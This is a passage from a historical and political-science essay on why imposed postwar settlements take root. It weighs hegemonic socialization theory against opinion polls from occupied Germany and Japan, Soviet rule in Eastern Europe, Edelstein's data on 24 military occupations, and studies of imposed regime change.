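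Leniency alone had not been enough in the 1920s. In 1925 an amnesty supported by nearly every party in parliament freed thousands of political offenders, and the republic's enemies thought they were owed it. Under the West German amnesties, a former Nazi could resume his career only as long as he did not work against the settlement. The Constitutional Court enforced that limit when it banned Remer's party, and the British enforced it when they arrested Naumann.

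## Hegemonic socialization and the change in beliefs

Most of the former Nazis who returned to office in West Germany in the 1950s obeyed the new rules because breaking them would have ended their careers. In *Socialization and hegemonic power*, published in the journal *International Organization*, G. John Ikenberry and Charles Kupchan set out the theory of hegemonic socialization, which holds that leaders who follow a powerful state's rules for long enough come to believe in them. If that is true, a settlement can outlast the threats and rewards that first made people keep it.

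### How obedience could become belief

Ikenberry and Kupchan describe three routes by which a hegemon can change what leaders in other countries think is right.

| Route | Order of events | Cases they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Normative persuasion | Persuasion → new norms → new policy | Wilson in Britain and France, 1917–19, largely a failure |
| External inducement | Threats and rewards → new policy → new norms | Britain and France after 1945 |
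| Internal reconstruction | Foreign rule and new institutions → new policy → new norms | Germany and Japan after 1945, British India |

Only persuasion changes leaders' beliefs before their behaviour. With inducement and reconstruction, leaders first do what the hegemon wants because it is paying, threatening or governing them, and their beliefs change later.

Ikenberry and Kupchan suggest several reasons why leaders who comply with a hegemon might come to believe in its principles. A government that obeys a foreign power looks weak at home, so its ministers claim to be acting on principle, and their rivals may take up the same principles with more enthusiasm. People also dislike acting against their own beliefs, and often find it easier to change the belief than the policy. Finally, officials who spend years working in the hegemon's institutions get used to the assumptions behind them.

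"Socialization and Hegemonic Power" (Ikenberry and Kupchan, 1990) proposes three hypotheses. First, socialization happens mainly after wars and political crises, when the old leaders and their ideas have lost credibility. Second, it has to reach the ruling elite, because popular enthusiasm alone will not change what a state does. Third, it follows coercion or material reward, because persuasion is too weak without them. The paper adds that norms spread more easily if they are close to what people already believe, and that the hegemon usually has to adjust its own ideas in the process.

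Leaders who adopt a hegemon's norms may turn them against it. In India, Britain created an English-speaking class of lawyers, officials and teachers who helped it to govern cheaply. By the end of the nineteenth century, the same class was demanding representative government for Indians. In Egypt, which it occupied in 1882, Britain ruled through the existing landowners and merchants and changed the schools and courts very little. Once these allies became less willing to help, Britain had to rely on its own people and on force. The number of British officials in Egypt rose from 286 in 1896 to 662 in 1906, and Britain granted formal independence in 1922. Ikenberry and Kupchan think socialization explains much of the difference between the two countries. The comparison is loose, though, because Britain had wanted Egypt chiefly to protect the Suez Canal and had ruled parts of India for over a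 century before it occupied Egypt.

### Wilson's failure, and the Germans

In December 1918 crowds in France and Britain welcomed Woodrow Wilson as a hero, but the two countries' leaders resisted much of his programme. Ikenberry and Kupchan attribute this resistance to domestic politics. Early in 1918 the Russian Revolution and weariness with the war had strengthened the left, and Lloyd George adopted some liberal war aims to hold his government together. Victory then restored the conservatives' standing. In France the left had never been strong enough to threaten Clemenceau.

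They also say that Wilson offered no military or economic help in return for the concessions he wanted. This is not quite right, because the promised defence treaty helped persuade Clemenceau to give up his plans for the Rhineland. That exchange fits their third hypothesis well, although there is no sign that Clemenceau came to share Wilson's views.

The case is about the victors, so it cannot explain why German leaders did not come to accept the peace. By the theory's standards, Germany in 1918 was a more promising place for Wilson's ideas than Britain or France. Defeat had discredited the monarchy, and the new government had asked for peace on Wilson's terms. In January 1919 the Social Democrats, the Catholic Centre Party and the liberal Democratic Party, which together wrote the republic's constitution, won 76 percent of the vote. In June 1920, a year after Germany signed the treaty, they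 won 44 percent. The treaty was one reason, since these parties were the closest to Wilson and had gained little from that. Another was that many workers moved further left after the Kapp putsch.

From 1924 Germany received rewards, including American loans, a seat in the League and the early departure of Allied troops. This resembles external inducement, and German policy changed as the theory predicts. It is much harder to tell whether beliefs also changed, because there were no opinion polls. The moderate result of the 1928 election is compatible with growing acceptance of the settlement, but also with voters being concerned about wages.

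The nationalists' proposal in the 1929 referendum won far less than the half of the electorate it needed, but this is weak evidence that Germans had come to terms with the peace. The proposal would have obliged the government to repudiate the war-guilt clause and reject the Young Plan, and it would also have made ministers who signed such agreements liable to prosecution for treason. Voters who objected to the peace could have stayed at home because they did not want Stresemann's colleagues in prison. When parliament approved the Young Plan in March 1930, by 265 votes to 192, its supporters defended it largely as a way to free the Rhineland.

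This points to a weakness in the theory's account of how leaders justify compliance. German ministers in the 1920s had to justify it, and the argument that worked was that compliance would bring revision sooner. In the compliance condition, American loans raised *s*, the value of life under the settlement, while ministers' speeches maintained *V*, the value of a successful revision. Adenauer could tell voters that West Germany was joining a community of free nations, a reason to comply that did not also encourage them to want the settlement undone.

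### Britain and France after 1945

Britain and France were victors again in 1945, and both expected to recover their empires. France also wanted to keep Germany weak. The United States wanted open trade without separate economic blocs, and it wanted Germany to take part eventually.

The United States first used its money to pressure Britain. In return for a loan of $3.75 billion, Britain agreed to let holders of pounds exchange them freely for dollars and to negotiate away the trade preferences within its empire. Britain made the pound convertible in July 1947 but lost dollars so fast that it had to suspend convertibility after five weeks. According to Ikenberry and Kupchan, the Truman administration then turned to gentler inducements, above all Marshall aid, which strengthened centrist politicians against communists and defenders of empire.

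The Americans also changed their position. They accepted exceptions to free trade so that European governments could protect employment and pay for welfare, a compromise that the political scientist John Ruggie called "embedded liberalism". Left-wing parties had feared that open markets would prevent economic planning, and the compromise partly eased this fear. European leaders agreed with American norms more easily once those norms were closer to their own.

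Ikenberry and Kupchan conclude that by the middle to late 1950s the socialization of western Europe had succeeded, and that Europeans were shedding the norms of colonial rule. The claim about colonial rule is doubtful. France fought to keep Indochina until 1954 and Algeria until 1962. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, and Britain stopped largely because Washington blocked financial help while the pound was under pressure. Washington would not have needed to do this if British leaders had adopted American views about empire. The evidence for socialization is stronger in trade, since Britain and France kept lowering tariffs long after Marshall aid ended.

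The British and French cases show that a hegemon can win over governments without occupying their countries, but they were easier cases. Britain and France had working democracies, so the Americans tried to change only their foreign policies. In Germany and Japan, the Americans thought they had to change the government and the schools first.

### A hegemon that ties its own hands

Socialization is one explanation of why weaker states consent to a hegemon's order. In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry offered another, strategic restraint, which does not require anyone to change their beliefs. A state that has just won a great war has more power than it is likely to have later. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, and its reassurances are hard to believe. It can make these reassurances more believable by exercising its power through alliances and other institutions that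 are difficult to leave and in which its partners have a say. The partners then have less reason to resist, and the hegemon gets an order that may survive its own decline.

This is also a commitment problem, but after 1945 the country whose promises others had to trust, the United States, was already far stronger than the rest.

In his article of the same year, Ikenberry gives the compromises over postwar trade as one example of restraint. He also quotes Walther Leisler Kiep, a West German Christian Democrat, who wrote in 1972 that the alliance with America "provides a second constitution for our country". Kiep evidently no longer saw the alliance as something the victors had imposed, although his party had negotiated it.

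Washington did not always restrain itself, though its restraint is easier to see in comparison with Soviet conduct. A footnote in the same article reports speculation in the 1950s that a Social Democratic chancellor might ask American troops to leave. An official in the Eisenhower administration joked that the United States would respond by doubling their number. In August 1971 Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a surcharge on imports, without consulting the allies whose economies depended on both decisions.

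Accounts of the postwar order usually discuss strategic restraint and socialization together, but the two imply different things about how that order might end. Allies who cooperate because the hegemon restrains itself should reconsider when it stops, while allies who have adopted its norms may keep following them anyway and even criticize the hegemon for breaking them.

### What Germans believed under the occupation

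In October 1945 the American military government (OMGUS) began to poll people in its zone and in Berlin. Its first survey had only 365 respondents, but by January 1948 it was interviewing about 4,000 at a time. *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) reprints the surveys' best-known question: "Was National Socialism a bad idea, or a good idea badly carried out?"

*Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism*, a summary reproduced in Merritt and Merritt (1970), covers surveys that asked Germans whether National Socialism was "a good idea badly carried out" or "a bad idea". In November 1945, 53 percent chose "a good idea badly carried out" and 41 percent "a bad idea". By July 1946 the figures were 42 and 48 percent, but in August 1947 they were 55 and 35 percent. In the August 1947 survey, 68 percent of respondents under thirty chose "a good idea badly carried out",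 as did 64 percent of Protestants and 50 percent of Bavarians, most of whom were Catholic.

In the two years when the Americans were doing most to remake German institutions, support for the idea of Nazism did not fall. The survey question was a poor one, since a person could choose "good idea" while thinking only of full employment. But other answers were consistent with this result. According to OMGUS, about four in ten respondents thought some races were more fit to rule than others, and large majorities preferred a government that guaranteed jobs to one that promoted personal liberty. Fewer and fewer accepted that the German people shared responsibility for the war. In 1945 more people would have chosen communism than Nazism if forced to pick one, but by 1947 more would have chosen Nazism. Papers Past's *German View of Nazi-ism*, a newspaper report of June 1949, says the military government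 was still complaining of the same trend. Since the occupiers were asking the questions, respondents had more reason to hide sympathy for Nazism than to exaggerate it.

Hunger probably explains some of this. The share who named food as their main worry rose from 17 percent in 1945 to 53 percent in 1948, and a regime that had kept people fed for most of the war may have looked better with each winter.

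Most respondents, however, were not hostile to the Americans. Another OMGUS summary found that about 35 percent considered the occupation a humiliation and about 55 percent did not. Confidence in American efforts to rebuild Germany fell from 70 percent in 1945 to 44 percent in 1947, then recovered to 55 percent in January 1948, possibly because of the Marshall Plan. Most people wanted the Americans to reconstruct the country quickly to keep it from communism. Many Germans seem to have wanted American help without sharing American beliefs. Such acceptance was self-interested at best and depended on the help arriving.

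### Beliefs after the occupations

The Allensbach institute polled West Germans about the past for decades. In 1959 the American political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba surveyed about a thousand people in each of five countries, including West Germany, for *The Civic Culture* (1963). *Hegemony and socialisation of the mass public* (Wang 2003) collects poll results for Japan from the *Asahi* newspaper and its yearbooks.

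| | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| West Germans who blamed Germany for the outbreak of war in 1939 | 32% (1951) | 62% (1967) |
| West Germans who would accept the Oder–Neisse border | 8% (1951) | 51% (1969) |
| West Germans who named political institutions as a source of national pride | 7% (1959) | 31% (1978) |
| Japanese who liked the constitution | 21% (1955) | 58% (1987) |
| Japanese opposed to revising Article 9 | 42% (1955) | 78% (1984) |
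| Japanese who thought the security treaty good for Japan | 36% (1960) | 52% (1993) |

In both countries, governments complied long before most people approved. In 1955, the year West Germany joined NATO, 48 percent of West Germans told the Allensbach institute that Hitler would have been one of Germany's greatest statesmen if not for the war, and 32 percent still said so in 1967. In the 1951 poll on Germany's best years, the period before 1914 came first with about 45 percent, just ahead of Hitler's peacetime years.

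Almond and Verba found West Germans well informed and conscientious about voting, but detached from their political system. Only 7 percent mentioned political institutions when asked what made them proud of their country, compared with 46 percent in Britain and 85 percent in the United States. West Germans were far more likely to mention the economy or the qualities of the German people. The survey took place ten years after the Basic Law and well into the economic boom, so prosperity had not yet given people much attachment to democracy.

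The timing of the German figures therefore fits "acts before beliefs", though much else changed in those decades. People grew richer, and the trials of the 1960s made Nazi crimes harder to ignore. Generational replacement is too slow to explain most of the shift, and since people under thirty had been the most favorable to Nazism in 1947, many of them must have changed their minds in middle age.

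On the loss of the eastern territories, the largest in the settlement, West German public opinion moved before the government did, which was not the usual order. Half of West Germans were ready to accept the Oder–Neisse line in 1969, a year before Willy Brandt's government recognized it. The hegemon contributed rather little to this change. The western powers had not pressed Bonn hard to give up its claim, and the main arguments for doing so came from inside the country. In a 1965 memorandum, for example, the Protestant church, to which many expellees belonged, called for reconciliation with the eastern neighbours.

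In Japan, the Americans paid particular attention to intellectuals. Kadia's *Transnational Knowledge, American Hegemony* describes how they won over social scientists, many of whom had done research for the empire and almost none of whom had lost their jobs in the purge. The occupation's official explanation was that the army and the bureaucracy had forced scholars to serve the war. Professors had every reason to agree, and they could best support this explanation by embracing democracy and peace. By the middle of the occupation, the Americans had sent nearly 1.25 million English-language books to Japan, and their twenty-three libraries there eventually drew as many as two million visitors a year. Some of the teachers had less idealistic motives. David Sills, a graduate student from Yale, later called himself "a pure mercenary" who had gone to Japan to pay for his studies.

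Kadia's account is good evidence of how self-interest can start a change of belief, at least among scholars. The theory is about policymakers, many of whom were slower to change. In a survey published in 1958, 52 percent of the governing party's members of parliament wanted Japan to be neutral in the Cold War, and only 37 percent favoured military alignment with the United States. By 1968, 87 percent wanted to keep the security treaty. Wang treats this as a major shift among politicians, and it probably was one, but the questions differed. A politician could prefer neutrality in principle and still think it unwise to end a treaty already in force.

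The public was also slow to support the security treaty. In 1969, seventeen years after the first version took effect, 37 percent of Japanese thought it good for the country and 34 percent thought it bad. In 1978 the figures were 49 and 13 percent. Wang attributes the change to economic growth, the return of Okinawa in 1972 and the end of the Vietnam War. The last two suggest that people liked the treaty better when it seemed less likely to involve them in a war, which is a simpler explanation than socialization. The divide between the parties also changed little. Between 1964 and 1990, support for belonging to the western camp rose from 83 to 90 percent among the governing party's voters and from 35 to 43 percent among Socialist voters.

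### When the hegemon changes its mind

Ikenberry and Kupchan admit that while a hegemon is strong, it is hard to tell whether other states comply out of fear or conviction. They suggest examining what happens when its power declines, because an order that then survives must rest on something besides force. They wrote in 1990 that American dominance was already declining. But over the next eight years, according to Ikenberry, the American economy grew by 26 percent, Europe's by 17 percent and Japan's by 7 percent, so the test did not take place when they expected.

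A second way to separate fear from belief is to look at what happens when the hegemon changes its mind. Governments that were only obeying should follow it, while those that have adopted its earlier norms may refuse. Article 9 of Japan's constitution is the clearest example. MacArthur's staff wrote the ban on armed forces, but from 1950 Washington wanted Japan to rearm, and in November 1953 Vice President Richard Nixon said in Tokyo that the ban had been a mistake. Japanese governments then cited Article 9 to refuse the larger army the Americans wanted, and public opposition to changing it nearly doubled over the next thirty years. In 2003 Germany refused to take part in the American invasion of Iraq, and most of its voters agreed.

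These refusals are better evidence of real belief than decades of cooperation. It is less certain that the Americans had taught the belief. Japanese people whose cities had burned in 1945 hardly needed Americans to teach them that war was terrible, and Ikenberry and Kupchan themselves write that new norms might have emerged in Japan without the occupation. But the Americans put the rejection of war into Japan's constitution, and later politicians found it very hard to remove.

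Elsewhere Japan behaved more like a state acting out of fear. In 1978 Prime Minister Fukuda Takeo was considering a peace treaty with China, and his party was split over it. According to Wang, Fukuda reopened talks only after President Jimmy Carter and his national security adviser had indicated that they did not object. Wang thinks Japan's China policy rested on a shared outlook rooted in public opinion, but Fukuda may have waited for Washington's signal simply out of caution towards Japan's protector.

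### Conversion, selection and voters

Many of the leaders who built the new order, such as Adenauer and Yoshida, did not need converting. The occupiers had in effect selected them by keeping their rivals out of office. The theory of hegemonic socialization therefore has to show that people who first opposed the order came to accept it.

In the early 1950s the West German Social Democrats opposed rearmament and membership of NATO because they feared that both would make unification impossible. They won 29 percent of the vote in 1953 and 32 percent in 1957, when Adenauer's party won an absolute majority. In 1959 they dropped most of their Marxist programme, and in June 1960 Herbert Wehner, one of their leaders, told parliament that they accepted the western alliances as the basis of foreign policy. Nine years later they led the government. This is close to the process Ikenberry and Kupchan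 describe, in which politicians out of power adopt new norms to build a winning coalition. Even if Wehner was insincere in 1960, a party that recruited members and trained ministers on that basis for a decade would have found it difficult to go back.

Japan's Socialists held out much longer. They accepted the security treaty and the legality of the Self-Defense Forces only in July 1994, when Murayama Tomiichi became prime minister in coalition with their old conservative opponents. At the next election the party fell from 70 seats to 15. Many of its politicians had already left for a new party, but its remaining voters had also lost their main reason to support it.

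In both cases, voters put pressure on the leaders. This supports Wang's main criticism of Ikenberry and Kupchan, that they look almost entirely at elites. Wang argues that once the mass public adopts a hegemon's ideas, politicians who do not share them must still act as if they did, because their careers depend on it. Hatoyama and Kishi disliked Article 9 but could not change it.

But Ikenberry and Kupchan are right about the early years. Between 1947 and 1955 most West Germans did not share the occupiers' beliefs, and the settlement held anyway because a few leaders wanted it and could deliver benefits. Public opinion seems to have mattered more later, when it kept their successors from abandoning the settlement.

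A further objection is that West German democracy had domestic origins. Ikenberry and Kupchan concede that postwar Germany would quite probably have moved toward political reform and economic liberalization without an occupation. Germans had elected a national parliament since 1871, and the drafters of the Basic Law drew on the liberal constitution of 1849 and their own experience of Weimar. Their best-known invention, the rule that parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor, was a response to the unstable governments of the 1920s and owed nothing to American practice. Japan had also introduced votes for all adult men in 1925 and had been governed by party cabinets until 1932.

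But almost all these traditions had existed in 1919 or soon afterwards, and they had failed to prevail. The occupations kept the democrats' enemies out of power for several years, and then connected democracy with protection and rising incomes. So the hegemon probably did more to make existing beliefs safe to hold and profitable to act on than to implant new ones. This would also explain why Ikenberry and Kupchan find socialization easier where the norms are already familiar.

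### The Soviet attempt in Eastern Europe

The Soviet Union tried internal reconstruction on a larger scale than the United States did. In Eastern Europe after 1945, it oversaw new constitutions and a much more thorough replacement of elites. Children learned Russian at school, and promising officials went to Moscow for training. All the conditions in the theory's hypotheses were present. The war had destroyed or discredited the old ruling groups, the new elites were receptive, and the Red Army supplied the coercion.

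Ikenberry and Kupchan suggest that some ideas spread more readily because of their moral appeal, as British liberalism did compared with Nazism. Communism also appealed to many Czechs at first. In the fairly free Czechoslovak election of May 1946, the Communists won 38 percent of the vote, more than any other party. Soviet domination later destroyed that appeal.

Some leaders clearly absorbed Soviet teaching. Imre Nagy had lived in the Soviet Union for about fourteen years before he returned to Hungary in 1944. Alexander Dubček, the Czechoslovak party leader in 1968, had spent much of his childhood there and later studied at the party school in Moscow. Both then tried to reform communism by appealing to its own principles, much as Indian lawyers had used British liberalism against Britain. On 1 November 1956 Nagy announced that Hungary would leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance,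 and Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later. In August 1968 the Soviet Union and four of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to end Dubček's reforms. American troops, by contrast, had left France when the French government told them to.

Reform-minded communists learned from these invasions that taking the official norms seriously was dangerous. The invasions also made it very difficult for local politicians to present obedience as a principle. A West German Social Democrat could win votes by accepting the western alliance, but a Hungarian communist had no competitive elections to win. Many people outside the party regarded its leaders as Moscow's agents, a view that was hard to dispute after 1956.

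Soviet rule brought Eastern Europe some economic benefits as well as extraction. By the 1970s the Soviet Union was selling its allies oil and raw materials below world prices, a considerable subsidy. Eastern Europe also industrialized quickly in the first postwar decades. But East Germans could see on television every evening how West Germans lived, and their own lives compared worse as time went on.

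Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to use force in Eastern Europe tested the Soviet order in the way Ikenberry and Kupchan wanted to test the American one. In June 1989 Poland held a partly free election, and the opposition won every seat it was allowed to contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. In East Germany's only free election, in March 1990, the former ruling party won 16 percent of the vote. Governments in the region had supported Soviet norms for forty years, but almost all of them lost power within a year after Gorbachev removed the threat of force.

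Eastern Europe shows that occupation, new institutions and a trained elite are not enough to produce lasting acceptance. It does not isolate the effect of belief, because the region also differed from the West in prosperity, elections and the hegemon's restraint. Some of the elite had apparently complied for reasons other than belief all along. Gyula Horn had served in the militia that helped suppress the Hungarian revolution after 1956. As prime minister from 1994 to 1998, he led the government that negotiated Hungary's entry into NATO.

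## How other occupations and imposed settlements fared

Nearly all of the six proposed causes, from complete defeat to the socialization of leaders, were present in West Germany after 1945 and absent in the Versailles case. Comparing the two therefore cannot show whether one cause mattered or all six did. Adding Japan hardly helps, because it had nearly the same combination of causes as West Germany.

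Germany was industrial, mostly German-speaking and familiar with elections in both 1919 and 1945, so those features can't by themselves explain why only the later settlement took root. Finding out which of the victors' policies mattered requires cases with only some of them, such as the occupation of a whole country that shared no enemy with its occupier, or a harsh treaty with little force behind it.

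### Twenty-four occupations

In the wars since 1815, Edelstein found 24 military occupations he thought he could judge. All but one, Israel's in the West Bank and Gaza, had ended. He defines an occupation as temporary control of territory by a state that intends from the start to return it. This excludes colonies and Germany's rule over wartime France, which Germany intended to keep. He also leaves out United Nations missions, because the inhabitants often welcome them, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe, because he could find no clear end date for it before 1989.

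One study counts an occupation as a success if it protected the occupier's interests long after the troops left and the result justified the expense and losses. By that standard, seven occupations succeeded, four had mixed results and thirteen failed.

Edelstein argues that occupations need years to achieve anything, but the longer they last, the more the inhabitants resent them and the more the occupier wants to go home. He proposes three conditions that give the occupier more time. The inhabitants need help, usually because war has wrecked their country. They and the occupier fear the same outside enemy. And they believe the occupier's promise to leave and hand power to an independent government.

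| | Occupations | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Help with rebuilding** | | | | |
| Needed | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Partly needed | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Not needed | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| **Threat** | | | | |
| Shared external threat | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Internal threat | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| No threat | 11 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| **Promise to leave** | | | | |
| Credible | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly credible | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
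| Not credible | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| **Type of occupation** | | | | |
| Comprehensive | 17 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Security | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

These counts follow Edelstein's appendix.

### Threat or period?

A shared external threat looks like by far the best predictor of success. If the seven successes had been distributed at random among the 24 occupations, there would be about a 1 in 2,900 chance that at least six of them were among the seven occupations with such a threat.

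But all seven of those occupations began between 1943 and 1945. Only one other occupation in the set began in those years, the Soviet one in eastern Austria, and it failed. The date therefore predicts success almost as well as the threat does. By the same calculation, a match at least this close would arise by chance about 1 time in 760. The seven occupations also had other conditions in common. The United States ran or shared six of them, when it was richer than any previous occupier, and several of the occupied countries had just suffered the most destructive defeat in their history. Edelstein has no example of a shared threat from any other period, so his data can't separate the effect of the threat from the effects of these other conditions.

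Austria comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the Soviet Union occupied the east of the country and the western powers occupied the rest for the same ten years. Edelstein thinks people in both parts needed help, but only those in the west feared the same threat as their occupiers and believed their occupiers' promise to leave. The western occupation succeeded. The comparison is limited, however, because the main threat to the Soviet zone was its occupier, which was also taking reparations from it.

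His finding about ambition has the same problem. Over half of the comprehensive occupations had at least mixed success, compared with two of the seven security occupations, and he cautiously suggests that remaking a country may work better than just guarding it. But all of the successful comprehensive occupations began in 1943–45. Of the nine that began at other times, none succeeded and two had mixed results, which is no better than the security occupations. The ambition of the postwar Allied occupations may have been necessary for their success, but in other periods ambition was not enough.

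In Haiti, for example, the United States controlled the whole country from 1915 to 1934, longer than anyone occupied West Germany. It rewrote the constitution and ran elections. Smedley Butler, a Marine officer, described one in which officials found 400 people who would vote for the candidate they wanted, announced the polls five minutes beforehand and closed them two hours later. "Our candidates always win," he said. American interest faded once Germany no longer threatened the Caribbean, and Haiti was about as unstable when the troops left as when they arrived.

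These results are also hard to use to explain why a settlement takes root for a more basic reason, which is that Edelstein measures whether the occupier got what it wanted. He counts Soviet-occupied North Korea as a success because it stayed in the communist bloc, whether or not North Koreans accepted their new order. He counts the Philippines as a failure because the occupation was long and bloody and antagonized Japan, although the Americans gained bases there and the country later held elections. The British historian Niall Ferguson considers the British occupation of Egypt a success because it protected the Suez Canal, while Edelstein calls it a failure. Edelstein admits that such judgements are subjective. He also concedes that his conditions are partly effects of success, because people are more likely to see an occupation as necessary, and to trust the occupier, when it is going well.

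### Promises to leave

No occupation succeeded where the inhabitants did not believe the occupier's promise to leave. This result depends less on the 1940s, since most of the twelve cases come from other periods. Egyptians had the most reason not to believe the promise. By one count, Britain declared its intention to withdraw nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907. Evelyn Baring, who governed Egypt in practice for much of that period, remarked that many officials had arrived "with evacuation on the brain" and that every one had recovered. Britain's last troops were still in Egypt in the 1950s.

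A firm deadline for withdrawal does not solve the problem. It reassures people only if they believe it, and then the occupier's opponents can just wait for the troops to leave. NATO countries promised in 1995 that their force in Bosnia would leave after twelve months, and the former enemies used the time to prepare to fight again. Edelstein prefers gradual withdrawal that depends on cooperation. In Italy after 1943, the Allies handed southern districts back to Italian officials as the front moved north, so Italians elsewhere could see what they would gain by cooperating.

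Conditions can also create bad incentives. The United States left Cuba in 1902 but kept a right to return if there was disorder. That gave the opposition Liberals a reason to cause disorder when they lost the election of 1905. American troops returned in 1906.

An occupation by several countries should make the promise to leave more believable, because they are unlikely to agree on building an empire. Of the nine occupations that were at least partly multilateral, four succeeded, two had mixed results and three failed. One of the failures was the Rhineland, where the Allies also had a schedule for leaving and a clause that rewarded early compliance. By Edelstein's standards the promise there was highly credible, and the Allies left ahead of schedule.

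### France after 1815

Edelstein gives the Rhineland occupation the same ratings as the Allied occupation of northern France from 1815 to 1818. In both he sees a population that needed help, no shared threat and a credible promise by several powers to leave. He also classes both as security occupations and puts both forces at about 150,000 men. His three conditions therefore cannot explain why the occupation of France succeeded, the only one outside the 1940s to do so, while the Rhineland occupation failed.

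Marcum treats France as a puzzle for the theory of shared threats. He adds that the occupying army deliberately avoided coercion, so force doesn't explain French compliance either. His own theory, which he tests on 137 occupations that followed wars between states from 1815 to 2003, concerns the occupied country's leaders and what they stand to lose by complying. In 1814 the Allies had given France a mild treaty and put Louis XVIII on the throne. When Napoleon returned the next spring, Louis fled. After Waterloo the Allies restored him, imposed harsher terms, and this time left an army to make sure his government carried them out.

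Louis had more to gain from complying than German ministers did a century later. He owed the Allies his throne, and the Bonapartists, who were the most likely to tear up the treaty, would also have removed him. The terms were milder too. France lost some border districts but kept roughly its frontiers of 1790. It owed a fixed indemnity of 700 million francs, which it covered with the help of loans from British and Dutch bankers, whereas Germany in 1919 did not yet know what it would owe.

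In 1818 the victors also let France into the councils of the great powers, just as their troops were leaving, and secretly renewed their alliance in case France attacked again. Their successors did neither after 1919. Germany waited more than six years for a seat in the League, and by then the alliance against it had broken up. The commitment problem was also less severe with France, because France was not about to outgrow its neighbours as Germany was.

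France complied for a long time, but it is doubtful that the settlement ever took root. In March 1848 the foreign minister of the new republic, Alphonse de Lamartine, announced that the treaties of 1815 no longer existed in law, though France would respect the borders in practice. Napoleon III, who openly hated the treaties, acquired Savoy and Nice in 1860. Until then, most French governments had disliked the terms but kept them, partly because the other powers were still watching.

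### When the terms do not fit the balance of force

In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), Werner and Yuen argue that a peace is precarious if either side thinks it could get better terms by fighting again, and that inspections and penalties may not be enough to preserve it. They found that ceasefires broke down significantly more often when outsiders had pressed the combatants to accept them. Ceasefires lasted longer when one side had consistently won the battles, because both sides then had similar expectations of how another war would go.

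Germany had mixed fortunes in the First World War. It defeated Russia in 1917, came close to Paris in the summer of 1918 and asked for an armistice that autumn. In the Second World War, it was retreating on every major front for most of the last two years.

*Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2020) qualifies the point about outsiders by comparing similar ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 with and without outside pressure. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown and military pressure with longer peace, while economic pressure made no lasting difference. This fits Werner and Yuen better than it may seem, because an outsider's readiness to use force changes what another war would bring, which speeches alone do not do.

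Two other treaties that the Allies imposed after 1918 show how much the balance of force mattered. Both were harsher than Versailles.

The Treaty of Sèvres, which the Ottoman government signed in August 1920, gave Greece the administration of Smyrna and its surroundings and promised an independent Armenia. It also put the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea under international control and marked out areas of French and Italian influence in Anatolia. About 50,000 British, French and Italian troops were occupying Istanbul, according to Edelstein, so the sultan's ministers could hardly refuse. But Mustafa Kemal and other nationalist officers had set up a rival government with an army in Ankara, out of the Allies' reach. They defeated Armenia in 1920, reached a settlement with France in 1921 and drove the Greek army out of Anatolia in September 1922. British troops remained at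 the straits, but France and Italy would not fight beside them, and few of the dominions wanted to.

The Allies then negotiated a new treaty at Lausanne in 1923, and Turkey largely kept it. When Turkey wanted to fortify the straits again in 1936, it asked for a conference and won permission at Montreux that July, four months after Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland without asking. Turkey had won the main terms it wanted at Lausanne, so it had little left to revise.

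The Treaty of Trianon, signed in June 1920, took about two-thirds of Hungary's territory and left some three million Hungarian speakers in neighbouring states. Hardly any Hungarian politician accepted these losses. Unlike Turkey, Hungary was surrounded by the countries that had gained from the treaty. Romanian troops had occupied Budapest in 1919, and Romania, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia soon formed an alliance to prevent revision. The treaty allowed Hungary only 35,000 soldiers.

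Hungary complied with the territorial terms for eighteen years. Then Germany began to break up the neighbouring states, and between November 1938 and April 1941 Hungary recovered land from Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia. Hungarians' opinion of the settlement had hardly changed, but anyone was now far less likely to stop them from breaking it. Hungary lost the recovered land after 1945. It signed treaties confirming its borders with Slovakia in 1995 and Romania in 1996, when it wanted to join NATO and the European Union and had a good deal to lose by refusing.

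A grim provision of the Lausanne treaty may have helped it last. Greece and Turkey agreed to a compulsory exchange of more than a million and a half people, which left each with a much smaller minority to protect in the other's territory. The expulsions after 1945 similarly reduced the German populations of Poland and Czechoslovakia. Versailles and Trianon, by contrast, had left millions of German and Hungarian speakers in the new states, and Hitler and the Hungarian government used them as a reason for intervening. Peace does not necessarily require expulsion, however. West Germany took in millions of expellees, and their demand for the lost lands faded as they prospered.

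### Imposed governments and peace between states

Foreign-imposed regime change, in which an outside power removes and replaces a state's government, has a larger statistical literature than occupation. In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) examined every period of peace that followed a ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001. They tested about a dozen possible influences on how long peace lasted, including shifts in the balance of power and earlier conflicts between the same states. Peace lasted longer where the war had ended with the victor imposing a new government. This benefit faded with time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference.

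The last result weakens the case that better drafting would have saved Versailles. The finding on puppets also fits Eastern Europe, where the imposed governments lost power once Moscow stopped protecting them. But a victor can usually impose a government only after an overwhelming victory, and the loser of such a war may keep the peace because it cannot fight, whoever governs it. Statistical controls can remove only part of the effect of such a defeat.

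In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Alexander Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke reach the gloomier conclusion that regime change damages relations between the two states more often than it improves them. Their wider sample included coups and covert operations outside wars. Their data run from 1816 to 2000 and record threats and minor clashes as well as wars, according to *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?*, Hashimoto's (2017) review of their article. Installing only a new leader led to more such disputes over the next five or ten years. Installing new institutions as well as a new leader made no clear difference, and restoring a former ruler led to fewer disputes.

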